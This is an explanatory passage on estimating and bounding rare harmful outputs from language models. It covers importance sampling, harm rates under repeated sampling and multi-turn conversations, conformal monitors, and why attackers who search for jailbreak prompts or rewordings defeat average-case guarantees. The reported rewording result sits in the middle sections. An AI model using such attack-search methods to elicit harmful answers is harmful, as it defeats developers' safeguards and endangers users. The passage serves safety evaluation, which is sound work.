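*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to full answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method shifts a model's hidden states to make harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a harm probability of around one in 10,000.

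These are estimates, not bounds. If the original model produces some kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

### Repeated attempts

A small chance of harm per answer becomes a large one over many answers. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% after 1,000 answers, 95% after 3,000, and about 99.995% after 10,000. To keep that chance below 5% over 10,000 answers, the rate per answer would have to be below about 5 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 584,000 sampled answers, none of them harmful, or about 58 samples for each of the 10,000 answers.

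Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. The table shows the share of requests that produced harm when the software always picked the most likely token and when it drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Most likely tokens | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
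| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Long conversations have a similar problem. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, the lower bound on the probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) bounds safety separately within groups of similar conversation states and for moves between groups, to slow this decline.

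### Users who search for bad prompts

Someone looking for a jailbreak searches for prompts that work rather than drawing them from the developer's test distribution. If one prompt in a billion always works, 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. The 0.1% limit on average harm will still be correct, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time. More samples would tighten the limit without solving this problem. Smoothing certificates also rely on sampling, but the software draws the altered copies, and an attacker can't change how it draws them.

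The attacker may not need to search much. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

They also used the estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts. If 99.9% of prompts have a harm probability below some level, the chance that 1,000 independently drawn prompts are all below it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear both in the data used to make the forecasts and in the data used to check them. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for new kinds of attack.

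### From tested prompts to their neighbours

Smoothness would extend a result from tested prompts to untested ones. If changing one token never raised the chance of harm by more than one percentage point, a prompt with at most a 0.1% chance of harm would have at most a 3.1% chance after any three substitutions. But this condition is weak for rare harms. It would allow a single substitution to raise the chance of harm from one in ten million to one in 1,000, which is a change of only 0.1 percentage points but makes harm 10,000 times as common. To be useful, the limit on the change per token would have to be about as small as the harm rate the developer will accept.

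Without smoothness, a developer can still test a random sample of a prompt's neighbours. If 3,000 random one-token substitutions in a 100-token prompt all lead to refusals under fixed decoding, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all such substitutions avoid a refusal. With 10 million possible substitutions, up to about 10,000 could still be successful attacks.

Other assumptions limit how far users' prompts can differ from the tested ones. The table starts from a tested average harm of at most 0.1%.

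| Assumption about new prompts | Limit on average harm |
|---|---|
| They come from the tested distribution | 0.1% |
| No prompt is more than 20 times as common as in the test | 2% |
| At most 2% of traffic comes from another distribution | About 2.1% |
| They are tested prompts with three tokens changed, and each change adds at most one percentage point | 3.1% |
| None | 100% |

The 20-fold limit works because each prompt's contribution to the average can grow by at most a factor of 20, however differently the model treats neighbouring prompts. But an attacker who repeats one rare prompt exceeds this limit in their own traffic, even if the average over all users barely changes.

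A developer who can check answers after deployment needs to assume less. An anytime-valid monitor updates its bound after each checked answer, and the bound stays valid however often the developer looks at it. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, such a method stayed within its error limits in all 16 test settings, including the adversarial stream. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a monitor with full feedback met the target in all 16 transfers between datasets, whereas the standard method missed it in 14. These methods need reliable feedback, which arrives too late to prevent a harm that is unacceptable even once.
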